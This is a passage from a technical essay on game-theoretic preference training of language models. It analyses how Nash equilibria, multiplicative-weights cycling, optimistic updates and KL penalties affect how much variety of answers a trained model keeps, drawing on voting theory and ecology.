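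The optimistic argument depends on how many real prompts lack a majority winner, but none of these works counts them. Counting every prompt with a cycle would overstate the number, because one answer can still beat all the others when the cycle is among mediocre answers, and the equilibrium is then pure. A direct test would collect many answers to the same prompt, have a large and varied group of people compare every pair, and check whether one answer wins a majority against each of the others.

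### Answers left out of the mix

Suppose a prompt does have a cycle at the top. The Nash policy is then mixed, but it may still leave out many of the answers in the cycle. Liu and colleagues give this example, where each cell is the share of people who prefer the row's answer:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
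| **D** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so all four are in the Smith set. The only Nash policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each and never gives D. Although D beats A two to one, it wins only 44% of the time against that mix.

This is normal in larger games. A *tournament* records only which answer wins each pair. *Optimal strategies for random tournament games* (Reeves and Fisher, 1995) studies tournaments in which a coin flip settles every pair. Its results imply that the equilibrium uses about half of the options in almost all large tournaments, as *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments* (Scott and Fey, 2010) notes.

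*The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) generalizes the result to games in which the size of each victory also varies, provided the distribution of games has a certain symmetry. Every set with an odd number of options is then equally likely to be the support, with probability $2^{-(n-1)}$, and sets with an even number almost never occur. With eleven answers, the support contains 5.5 on average, and the chance that all eleven are in it is 1 in 1,024.

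This undercuts Liu and colleagues' suggestion that training could preserve preferences for every response. They base it on the observation that in large random tournaments the Smith set almost always contains every answer. That observation is correct, and *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) reports it too, along with the result that the support contains only half of the answers. An answer in the Smith set is eligible for the mix but may still be left out of it.

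The share of answers that remain may be less than half. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) describes earlier work that used more realistic models of voters and found that most methods of selecting winners from a tournament left far fewer options than they do in random tournaments.

Ecologists have used the same mathematics to explain why so many species coexist. Stefano Allesina and Jonathan Levine proposed in 2011 that competing species survive together because none beats all the others. According to Larsen and Haine's (2015) summary, the theory predicts that up to half of the species pool will coexist, and that more species will survive when more resources are scarce. Later evidence gives the idea less support. *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* reports that in some experimental communities only 0 to 0.3% of species triplets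 had the rock-paper-scissors pattern. Species differ from a language model's answers, but this finding is a reason not to assume that cycles are common just because a random model produces them.

The surviving answers don't get probability in proportion to their popularity either. Suppose 45% of people prefer A to B to C, 30% prefer B to C to A, and 25% prefer C to A to B. Then A beats B 70 to 30, B beats C 75 to 25, and C beats A 55 to 45.

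| Answer | First choice of | Share in the Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 10% |
| C | 25% | 40% |

C has the fewest first choices but gets four times as much probability as B. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability depends on the margin between the other two. B gets little because C beats A only narrowly.

If A's group grows to 49% and B's shrinks to 26%, the policy's shares become 50%, 2% and 48%. Once A's group passes 50%, A is the majority winner and its share jumps to 100%. This shift of a percentage point or two in public opinion reduces the policy's effective number of answers from about 2.2 to one.

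### Changing the payoff

If the equilibrium drops too many answers, one response is to change the game's payoff. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the win rate $P(y \succ y')$ with $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$, where $\Psi$ can be almost any function, and ask which choices of $\Psi$ have good properties (*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*).

For the solution to always pick a majority winner when one exists, $\Psi$ must give a win at least as high a value as a tie, and a loss a strictly lower value than a tie. Beyond that, the exact values don't matter. Shi and colleagues regard this as robustness, since a preference model can get every percentage wrong and still lead to the right answer if it gets each majority right. It also limits variety, because no $\Psi$ that meets this condition splits probability between a narrow majority winner and a close rival.

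For the solution to be mixed whenever there is no majority winner, a second condition must hold, assuming that $\Psi$ is continuous at one half:

$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) \geq 2\,\Psi(\tfrac{1}{2})$$

The payoffs for a win and for a loss by the same margin must add up to at least twice the payoff for a tie. For the plain win rate and the log odds of winning, the two amounts are equal. When they are equal, the solution also stays inside the Smith set.

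The square root of the win rate violates the condition. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and 51% of people prefer each of the three to D. An even mix of A, B and C guarantees an average payoff of only 0.57, because, compared with a tie, a total defeat lowers the payoff more than a total victory raises it. Always answering D guarantees $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.70$. The solution is therefore to give D every time, even though a majority prefers each of the other answers to it.

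Developers could violate the conditions by accident. A preference model that reads two answers in order may give A a 60% chance of beating B and B a 45% chance of beating A, though these should sum to 100%. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in practical use, including the one in Wu and colleagues' self-play method, don't guarantee this, and that training may then give probability to answers outside the Smith set.

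The more ambitious goal is to make the solution match a chosen distribution. If 51% of people prefer the river metaphor and 49% prefer the thief, we might want the model to give the two answers in those proportions. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the natural target for any number of answers is $\pi^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$, which gives any two answers in the same ratio as people's preferences between them.

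Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no payoff function makes every target distribution the unique solution of its game. They assume that the payoff between two different answers is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, because under Bradley-Terry a comparison reveals only this ratio. The function must be the same for every target and any number of answers, and an answer compared with itself must always earn the same constant payoff.

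The proof begins from what uniqueness requires. If the target $\pi^*$ gives every answer some probability and is the only solution, it must earn the same payoff against every answer the opponent might give:

$$\sum_i \pi_i^*\, \alpha_{ij} = t^* \quad \text{for every } j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the payoff of answer $i$ against answer $j$. If a little target probability moves from one answer to another, the equation must still hold with the same payoff function. With five or more answers, no smooth payoff function can satisfy the equation for all such targets.

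A suitable game does exist if the payoff may depend on the number of possible answers, $n$. In that game, the players earn a bonus of $n$ for giving the same answer. For a language model, $n is enormous and unknown, so this is little help in practice. The theorem also covers only games without a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Adding such a penalty changes the problem and can keep answers that would be lost without it.

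### The same rule in voting theory

Voting theorists call the unpenalized Nash policy a *maximal lottery*. Germain Kreweras introduced it in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. Voters rank the candidates, and the rule finds a lottery over candidates that no other lottery beats in expected majority comparisons. The rule then draws the winner from that lottery. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, confirm that for one prompt with a finite list of answers, Nash training without a penalty seeks exactly this policy.

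Despite its name, a maximal lottery is not random when there is a majority winner, because it gives that candidate all the probability. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) therefore calls maximal lotteries "probabilistic Condorcet winners", and shows that the sets of votes that allow more than one are negligible.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue for using the rule to train language models in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Their main complaint about RLHF is that it can overrule a majority. A Bradley-Terry reward model, fitted without restrictions, ranks answers by their average win rate against the others, which is an old voting method called the Borda count. Suppose two people in five rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. A majority puts blue first, but red has the higher average win rate because everyone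 prefers it to green. If green is removed, blue has the higher average, so the result depends on an option that nobody ranks first.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this in a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They asked it for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 artificial comparisons from the population above. The version trained with RLHF almost always answered red, and the version trained by self-play almost always answered blue. When the population's preferences formed an even cycle, the self-play version gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF version settled on green. The experiment shows that training can find the lottery in a game with three one-word answers. Self-play kept some variety only in the cyclic population, which illustrates the theorem of Liu and colleagues.

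Another argument concerns duplicates, since language models produce many versions of the same answer. The Borda count can change when one view appears in more versions than another, but maximal lotteries ignore exact copies, so twenty identical river metaphors together get no more probability than one would. Halpern and colleagues caution that near-copies can still change the lottery, however close they are. And if two versions do equally well against every other answer but 50.1% of people prefer the first to the second, the second gets no probability. This may be fine for paraphrases, but it removes variety of wording even when the equilibrium is mixed.

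Two more general results also support the defenders' case. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets a version of those conditions adapted to lotteries.

Halpern and colleagues describe the other result, a guarantee on *distortion*, which compares the best average satisfaction any policy could achieve with what the chosen policy achieves in the worst case. If each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, maximal lotteries have the smallest worst-case distortion, up to minor terms, of any rule that uses only anonymous pairwise comparisons.

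These are good reasons to prefer the rule to the Borda count, but they don't show that it preserves variety. Its defenders consider it a merit that a majority winner excludes every other option. That is reasonable in an election, because a town can have only one mayor at a time. But a language model answers the same question for thousands of people and could give some of them the second-best answer, so the usual reason for excluding the other options is much weaker.

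## Preferences that run in a circle

When preferences form a cycle, the Nash policy can give every answer some probability. Defenders of preference games hope for this outcome, but the standard training update does not reach it. The update circles the equilibrium and drifts outward, nearly eliminating answers that the equilibrium would keep.

### An equilibrium that keeps every answer

The three-group example of Munos and colleagues has a Nash policy of this kind. The first group makes up $1/3 - \varepsilon$ of the population, and the other two make up $1/3 + \varepsilon/2$ each. The Nash policy gives answers A and B probability $1/3 + \varepsilon/2$ each and answer C probability $1/3 - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, B beats A 62 to 38, A beats C 69 to 31, and C beats B 69 to 31.

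| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 23.3% | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| The group's one firm preference | B over A | A over C | C over B |
| Probability of the preferred answer in the Nash policy | 38.3% | 38.3% | 23.3% |

This policy has 2.9 effective answers out of a possible 3. As before, maximizing a fitted reward without a penalty gives only A.

The mix isn't proportional to the sizes of the groups. The smallest group's favourite gets 38%, while a larger group's favourite gets 23%.

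### Circling the equilibrium

We define the payoff $f_i$ as answer $i$'s win rate against the current policy $x$ minus 0.5. Subtracting the same number from every payoff does not change the update.

The first is that the policy's average payoff, always one half before, is now always zero:

$$\sum_i x_i f_i = 0$$

The second concerns the Nash policy $\pi^*$. No answer wins more than half its comparisons against $\pi^*$, and the answers in $\pi^*$ win half on average, so each of them must win exactly half. If $\pi^*$ contains every answer, it therefore draws with every policy, including $x$:

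$$\sum_i \pi^*_i f_i = 0$$

Now take the KL distance from the equilibrium to the current policy, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| x) = \sum_i \pi^*_i \ln(\pi^*_i / x_i)$. Under the replicator equation, which is the limit of the update for very small steps, $\ln x_i$ grows at the rate $f_i$. So

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| x) = -\sum_i \pi^*_i f_i = 0$$

A policy that starts away from the equilibrium always stays the same distance from it. With three answers, the policy moves around a closed loop forever.

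In the game above, B does well when A is common. As B spreads, C starts to win, and as C spreads, A recovers. A small loop takes about 68 units of time, or 68 steps at a step size of 1.

The starting model determines the size of the loop. If it gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C's share will swing between about 2% and nearly 70%, and the policy will keep returning to 80%, 10% and 10%. A bias in the starting model therefore has a permanent effect here, whereas in the river and thief game it only delayed the result.

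The average policy over one full loop is the Nash policy. Every $\ln x_i$ returns to its starting value over the loop, so the payoffs of all three answers must average to the same number. Payoffs are linear in the policy, so the average policy gives all three answers equal payoffs, which is the condition for a Nash policy here. A model that spends part of each loop answering mostly A, part mostly B and part mostly C has the right mix on average, but may never have it at any one moment.

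This behaviour does not depend on the entropy term. Abbadi and colleagues study a family of continuous-time learning rules. They prove that, under every rule in the family, no region smaller than the whole space of policies attracts the paths around it if players can get from any combination of choices to any other by switching one at a time, with each switch benefiting the player who makes it. A cycle of three answers meets that condition, so none of these rules settles at the equilibrium.

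### Why real steps move outward

Training takes steps of finite size, and this turns the loop into a spiral. The multiplicative weights update sets $x_i' = x_i e^{\eta f_i}/Z$, where $Z = \sum_i x_i e^{\eta f_i}$. Substituting this into the KL distance gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| x') - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| x) = \ln Z - \eta \sum_i \pi^*_i f_i = \ln \sum_i x_i e^{\eta f_i}$$

By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The average payoff is zero, so the sum is at least $e^0 = 1$ and its logarithm is at least zero. The logarithm is zero only if all the payoffs are equal, which happens only at the equilibrium. A step from any other point increases the distance, whatever the step size.

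When the step size $\eta$ is small, each step increases the KL distance by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 V$, where $V$ is the variance of the payoffs under the current policy. Smaller steps therefore slow the drift away from the equilibrium but never reverse it. Near the equilibrium in this game, one loop at a step size of 1 increases the KL distance by nearly 80%. At a step size of 0.1, a loop takes about 680 steps and increases the distance by 6%.

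The table shows the exact update starting from an even mix, with a step size of 10, which is large enough to make the spiral visible within 20 steps.

| Steps | A | B | C | KL distance from equilibrium | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 34.5% | 62.2% | 3.3% | 0.31 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 9.4% | 2.6% | 88.0% | 1.26 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 98.9% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 2.15 | 1.1 |
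| 19 | 34.9% | 65.1% | 0.0002% | 2.51 | 1.9 |

The starting policy is almost at the equilibrium. After 14 steps the model answers A 99% of the time, and after 19 steps it answers C about once in 400,000 times. The effective number of answers rises again between steps 14 and 19, so a developer who measured variety only at the end might think training was going well.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this happens generally. In any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, the update moves away from the equilibrium towards the boundary, where at least one strategy has zero probability. The result holds even if the players use different or decreasing step sizes, and it extends to other learning rules such as gradient descent. If the equilibrium leaves some strategies out, their probabilities fall towards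 zero first, and the probabilities of the remaining strategies then spiral outward. This second case matters because equilibria of large games usually leave out many answers.

Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently reached the same conclusion for constant step sizes. Jensen's inequality shows only that the distance grows, but Cheung also rules out that the growth levels off. If the distance stayed below some limit, the policy would remain in a region away from both the boundary and the equilibrium. Each step in that region adds at least some fixed amount to the distance, so the distance would eventually pass the limit.

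Cheung also shows that a strategy can recover after nearly disappearing. If the equilibrium is unique and the steps are small enough, at least two strategies fall below any positive probability, however small, and then recover, infinitely often. The table shows the start of this pattern, where B falls to about 0.1% at step 12 and is the most common answer seven steps later.

### Shipping the last policy

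Researchers have long said that such methods "converge" to equilibrium, meaning that the average policy converges. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, object to that description because the policies themselves move away from equilibrium.

For a language model, the difference has practical consequences. Developers normally ship the *last iterate*, the final policy of the run. *GARIP* (2026) makes the same point about game-playing networks, where developers keep the last network and discard the earlier ones. With exact updates at SPPO's step size of 1,000, the three-group model would answer almost always A after one round, B after two and three rounds, and C after four. The shipped model's answer would depend on when training happened to stop. (A trained network would move much less.)

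An alternative is to ship the average of the past models. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call this prohibitive because it means storing and running every past model. That objection is strongest for long runs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, note that preference training typically uses about three rounds, so a developer could deploy the average directly. For each request, a server could pick one of three saved models at random and would need to run only that one.

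But the mixture of three rounds may not be close to the equilibrium either. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for the plain update. For a game of three answers starting from an even mix, the bound needs about 1,760 rounds to guarantee that no rival beats the averaged policy more than 55% of the time, and after three rounds it guarantees nothing. This is a worst-case bound, so actual performance may be far better.

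Munos and colleagues tried a form of averaging that doesn't require storing old models. The rival is a model whose parameters are a running average of past parameters. However, averaging the parameters of two networks only approximates averaging their answers, so the argument about loops doesn't apply exactly.

### Looking one step ahead

A small change to the update makes the last iterate converge. The plain update uses the payoffs at the current policy, which are out of date once the policy has moved. This lag matters in a cycle because making one answer more likely raises the payoff of the answer that beats it.

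The *extragradient* method computes a trial step, measures the payoffs there, then returns to the original policy and takes the real step with the new payoffs. The KL calculation above shows why this works. Let $f_i'$ be the payoff of answer $i$ against the trial policy. The distance now changes by

$$\ln \sum_i x_i e^{\eta f_i'}$$

The trial policy puts more probability on answers that beat $x$, so $x$ loses to it on average, by about $\eta V$. That contributes $-\eta^2 V$ to the change, and the Jensen effect contributes $+\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 V$ as before. The total is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 V$, so for small steps the policy moves inward by as much as the plain update moves it outward. In the three-group game with a step size of 1, one loop near the equilibrium now reduces the policy's distance from it by about 44%.

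The *optimistic* method saves the second measurement by guessing that payoffs will keep changing as they just did:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\,(2f_t(y) - f_{t-1}(y))\big)$$

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, were the first to prove that the last iterate of this method converges in zero-sum games, provided the equilibrium is unique. Zhang and colleagues build a version for language models. Under their bound, its average policy is guaranteed to reach the 55% level above within 42 rounds, compared with 1,760 for the plain update. They also prove that the last policy converges if the Nash policy is unique.

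Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, drop the uniqueness condition and instead require that some equilibrium include every answer. Their proof shows how the method restores an answer that has become rare. Suppose the policy has settled among the common answers, but a rare one would beat them. The rare answer's probability then grows exponentially. If the three-group model almost always answered B and gave C once in 400,000 times, C would need about 67 steps at a step size of 1 to catch up with B.

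Large random games rarely meet the requirement that every answer appear in some equilibrium. Chen and colleagues tested the method on constructed games with 10 and 100 answers, where it approached equilibrium faster than the alternatives. SPPO and two other methods that solve an inner optimization problem at each step did not converge on these games, possibly because the researchers allowed only ten inner steps. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the test on a language model.

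Zhou and colleagues combine the extragradient idea with a KL penalty, which makes the last policy converge quickly to the equilibrium of the penalized game. They also prove slower convergence to the equilibrium of the original game.

Convergence can be extremely slow when the equilibrium gives some answer little probability. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, study games whose only equilibrium uses every strategy. If $\delta$ is the smallest probability in it, their worst-case bound on the KL distance after $T$ steps has the form

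$$\exp\!\big(-e^{-1/\delta}\, T\big)$$

leaving out constants. They prove that no bound of this kind can depend much better on $\delta$. For the three-group game, $\delta = 0.233$ and $e^{-1/\delta}$ is about 0.014. For a 2% answer it is about $10^{-22}$. The policy has to pass close to the boundary to reach such an equilibrium, and there each step reduces the distance by almost nothing. Chen and colleagues have a milder dependence on the smallest probability, but their result covers only preference games and includes another constant that can itself be tiny. Either way, the answers most at risk are the ones the equilibrium uses least.

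Lazarsfeld and colleagues also find that win rates can improve while the mix of answers remains wrong. In some games, every policy in a long run stays far from the equilibrium in KL distance, even though the best of them becomes hard to beat.

This can happen in the earlier cycle whose Nash policy gave B only 2% of the time. A policy that never gives B, and instead gives A 51% of the time and C 49%, loses by at most 50.5 to 49.5. A developer who tracked only win rates would have no reason to notice that B was missing, even though it is the first choice of 26% of people.

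### Five samples at a time

The updates so far have used exact payoffs for all the answers, but real training uses only a few samples per prompt, five in SPPO. An answer with a probability of 1% is absent from five samples 95% of the time ($0.99^5 = 0.951$). At its lowest probability in the table, C would appear in about one of every 80,000 batches of five.

This can make a temporary dip permanent. Suppose C falls to 1 in 400,000 and no longer appears in the samples. Training then compares only A and B, and B beats A 62 to 38, so B takes over just as the river metaphor did. C would beat B 69 to 31, but the model never produces C, so the preference model never compares the two.

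Sampling also makes the payoffs noisy. Zhang and colleagues calculate that reliably estimating one answer's win rate to within 10 percentage points takes more than 100 comparisons. In the three-group game, the true win rates from an even starting mix are 52.5%, 47.5% and 50%, so errors of that size would be larger than the differences between them.

The errors push the policy away from the equilibrium even if they average out to zero, because Jensen's inequality also applies to the noisy payoffs, and noise adds to their variance. A policy at the equilibrium would stay there under exact updates, because all its payoffs are zero. Noisy updates move it a random step away, and the plain update then has no tendency to bring it back.

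The improved methods tolerate some noise. Zhou and colleagues prove that with noisy updates their penalized method still converges at the same rate, but stops at a distance from the equilibrium that grows with the variance of the noise. The standard proofs for optimistic methods assume exact payoffs. According to *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026), last-iterate results are still sparse when each player sees only the outcome of the action it took.

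Sampling matters more when an answer is specific to one prompt. Over SPPO's 20,000 prompts, a habit that occurs in 1% of answers, such as opening a story with dialogue, still appears about 1,000 times a round, and the network can apply what it learns from those cases to other prompts. But if a metaphor suits only one prompt, and the model uses it in 1% of its answers to that prompt, it probably won't appear in any of that round's comparisons.

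### Three strains of bacteria

Biologists have tested whether a cycle is enough to preserve variety among living competitors. In 2002 a team from Stanford and Yale grew three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* together. One strain produced a toxin, one was sensitive to it and one was resistant. The producer killed the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain outgrew the producer because making the toxin slows growth more.

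The team grew the strains for a week, or about 66 generations, in three settings. In the first, they shook the bacteria in a flask of liquid and moved a small sample to fresh liquid every day. In the second, the bacteria grew on a solid surface, and each day the team printed the pattern of colonies onto a new plate with a velvet cloth. The third was the same, except that they pressed the plate onto the cloth several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

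All three strains remained common on the undisturbed surface, where patches of one strain kept advancing into patches of another. In the flask, the producer and sensitive strains both fell below detectable levels, and only the resistant strain remained. The scrambled plates gave nearly the same result as the flask, so mixing caused the loss, not the difference between liquid and solid food.

The review *Spatial structure* explains how the benefit of producing a toxin depends on location. On a surface, a producer kills the cells around it, and its descendants move into the space. In a mixed flask, the producer still bears the burden of making the toxin, but every other cell benefits equally from the deaths, including cells that make no toxin.

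Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, developed a theory of the mixed case, using a population of $N$ individuals of three types. Two individuals meet at random, and the loser becomes a copy of the winner. In an infinite population, the mix of types follows the same closed loops as in the replicator equation. In a finite population, chance moves the mix from one loop to another, outward as easily as inward, until it reaches the boundary and a type dies out. One of the remaining two beats the other, so soon only one type is left.

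Extinction is therefore certain, but its timing is not. Reichenbach and colleagues find that the probability of extinction by time $t$ depends only on $t/N$. Starting from the equilibrium with equal rates, the first type dies out after about $0.62N$ units of time on average, or about 620 units for 1,000 individuals. Each individual has about one encounter per unit of time. Simulations with 100, 200 and 500 individuals matched the predicted curve well.

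They describe their theory as agreeing qualitatively with the flask experiment, and it does predict a single survivor. But it probably doesn't explain that experiment, because even a million cells would take about 620,000 units of time, and the flask lost two strains within 66 generations. The Stanford and Yale team's own simulation suggests a faster mechanism. When toxin producers were spread everywhere, they quickly wiped out the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then displaced them. The real bacteria's cycle of wins was too unbalanced to keep going when the strains were mixed, even without bad luck.

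Self-play is more like the flask than the plate, because each answer competes against answers sampled from the whole policy, so a rare answer has no local area where it can persist. The bacterial results are good evidence that a cycle alone doesn't guarantee coexistence, and that losing one competitor can quickly lead to losing a second.

These numbers don't carry over to a network, because it stores probabilities rather than a count of individuals, and nothing in it corresponds exactly to $N$. The nearest equivalent is the number of comparisons behind each update, since fewer comparisons mean more noise, but the $0.62N$ formula doesn't apply to it. A three-round run may also end before the policy completes one loop, in which case the policy may only have begun to drift.

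Unlike the flask, a language model can produce a missing answer again. This did little to help the thief metaphor, which still lost when it reappeared. In a cycle, however, a reappearing C would mostly be compared with B and would win 69% of its comparisons. A single chance sample of C could start its recovery, if the resulting update made C likely enough to appear in later samples.

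## An 80 to 20 split with a penalty for leaving the starting model

Suppose a model can answer "Write a short poem about autumn" in rhyme (A) or in free verse (B), and 80% of people prefer rhyme. Without a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the Nash policy never gives B, as in the river and thief examples. With the penalty, B always keeps some probability, which depends on the penalty's strength, $\tau$, and on how often the reference policy wrote free verse.

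### The equilibrium of the penalized game

Munos and colleagues charge both players, so the first player's payoff becomes

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \mu)$$

The penalty is meant to keep the model near answers that the preference model can judge accurately, or near a policy that developers already know to be safe, rather than to preserve variety. The paper proves that the penalized game has exactly one Nash policy.

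To find it, hold the opponent fixed at $\pi'$. The first player then maximizes an average win rate minus a KL charge. This is the RLHF problem with win rates in place of scores and $\tau$ in place of $\beta$, so the best reply is proportional to $\mu(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi')/\tau}$. At the equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\, e^{P(y' \succ \pi)/\tau}$$

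A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the exponential in the numerator is at least 1 and $Z$ is at most $e^{1/\tau}$. Each answer's probability is therefore at least $e^{-1/\tau}$ times its reference probability.

We can raise this floor, because a policy always wins exactly half its comparisons against itself. Dividing the equation by $e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}$ and summing over answers gives

$$\frac{1}{Z} = \sum_y \pi(y)\, e^{-P(y \succ \pi)/\tau} \geq e^{-1/(2\tau)}$$

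where the last step is Jensen's inequality. The floor is therefore $e^{-1/(2\tau)}$ times the reference probability. At $\tau = 0.1$, an answer that loses every comparison keeps at least 0.7% of the probability it started with. At $\tau = 0.01$, the guaranteed fraction is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which is no protection in practice.

### What free verse keeps

A's win rate is 0.3 higher than B's whatever the mix, so the equilibrium odds are

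$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)}\, e^{0.3/\tau}$$

The table gives B's share for two reference policies. The last column gives the share of an answer that nobody prefers, used in place of B, when the reference policy is evenly split.

| $\tau$ | B, even reference | B, reference gives it 1% | Answer nobody prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 38% |
| 0.22 | 20% | 0.25% | 9% |
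| 0.1 | 4.7% | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 0.03 | 0.005% | 0.00005% | 0.000006% |

With an even reference, B gets its proportional 20% when $\tau = 0.3/\ln 4$, or about 0.22. A 60 to 40 split needs a $\tau$ of 0.25 and a 90 to 10 split needs 0.18, so one setting comes close to proportional for many two-way splits. It can't be exact for all of them, much as no payoff function in the unpenalized game could match every target. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that a penalty strong enough to keep free verse at 20% also keeps a plainly bad answer at 9% if the reference policy gave it half the time, because unanimous rejection widens the gap in win rates only from 0.3 to 0.5.

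Munos and colleagues tried values well below 0.22 (0.02, 0.01, 0.008 and 0.005) and chose 0.008 for the models they compared. Even at 0.02, the equilibrium gives free verse about once in 3.3 million poems. At 0.008, it gives free verse about once in $2 \times 10^{16}$ poems. It gives the thief metaphor, which lost only 60 to 40, about once in 270,000 answers. An answer can keep a fifth of the probability at that setting only if it loses by no more than 51.1 to 48.9. The researchers' training may have stopped short of the equilibrium, so their models' answers could be more varied than these figures suggest.

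Assuming that the reference model splits evenly between A and B is also generous. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, drew two answers per prompt and found that one usually had nearly all of the pair's probability under the model before preference training. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra token lowers the probability of a text, so the imbalance between broad kinds of answer may be milder. Still, any such bias multiplies the odds at the equilibrium. With the penalty, a bias against B permanently lowers B's share, whereas without it the bias could only make B disappear sooner.

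### How Nash-MD gets there

The update that Munos and colleagues propose, *Nash-MD*, has two parts. It first pulls the current policy part of the way back to the reference, by a geometric mixture:

$$\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1 - \eta\tau}\, \mu(y)^{\eta\tau}$$

Then it takes a multiplicative weights step from that mixture, with the mixture also serving as the opponent:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)}$$

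In the poem game, let $L_t$ be the log odds of A against B at step $t$, and $L_\mu$ the log odds under the reference policy. The update is then

$$L_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\tau)\, L_t + \eta\tau L_\mu + 0.3\eta$$

The pull towards the reference grows as the policy moves away from it, while the push towards A stays at $0.3\eta$. They balance at $L_\mu + 0.3/\tau$, the equilibrium above. With an even starting mix, a step size of 1 and $\tau = 0.1$, B's share falls as follows.

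| Steps | Without the penalty | Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% | 12.4% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 0.00003% | 4.8% |
| Limit | 0 | 4.7% |

Without the penalty, training also reaches 4.7% at step 10, but the share then keeps falling. When there are two answers and the starting model gives them equal probability, the penalized equilibrium is always the point that unpenalized training reaches after $1/(\eta\tau)$ steps. The penalty therefore has the same effect as stopping early, except that the developer doesn't have to stop at the right moment.

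For games with any number of answers, Munos and colleagues prove that each step multiplies the KL distance to the equilibrium by at most $1 - \eta\tau$ and then adds at most $2\eta^2$. With a step size that shrinks as $2/(\tau(t+2))$, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_T) \leq \frac{8}{\tau^2 (T+1)}$$

where $\pi^*_\tau$ is the Nash policy of the penalized game. The last policy converges, not just the average. The bound also doesn't get worse when the equilibrium gives some answer very little probability, unlike the bounds for optimistic methods in the last section. It does get worse as $\tau$ shrinks. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps at $\tau = 0.1$ and 12.5 million at 0.008. These are worst cases for exact updates. The version for language models takes gradient steps instead, and mixes the two policies one token at a time, which isn't quite the same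 as mixing whole answers.

The penalty does more good when preferences form a cycle. Under the replicator equation, a policy $x$ circled the equilibrium at a constant distance. With the penalty, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, x) = -\tau \big[ \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, x) + \mathrm{KL}(x \,\|\, \pi^*_\tau) \big]$$

so the loop becomes an inward spiral. The destination is more varied too. In the earlier cycle whose Nash policy gave its three answers 50%, 2% and 48%, a penalty of $\tau = 0.1$ with an even reference changes the shares to 57%, 18% and 25%. The second answer, the first choice of 26% of people, goes from almost absent to fairly common.

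### A weak kind of mutation

Evolutionary models often keep rare types alive by adding mutation. Suppose that at a rate $m$, individuals switch to a type drawn at random from the reference policy. With an even reference, B's share $b$ in the poem game follows

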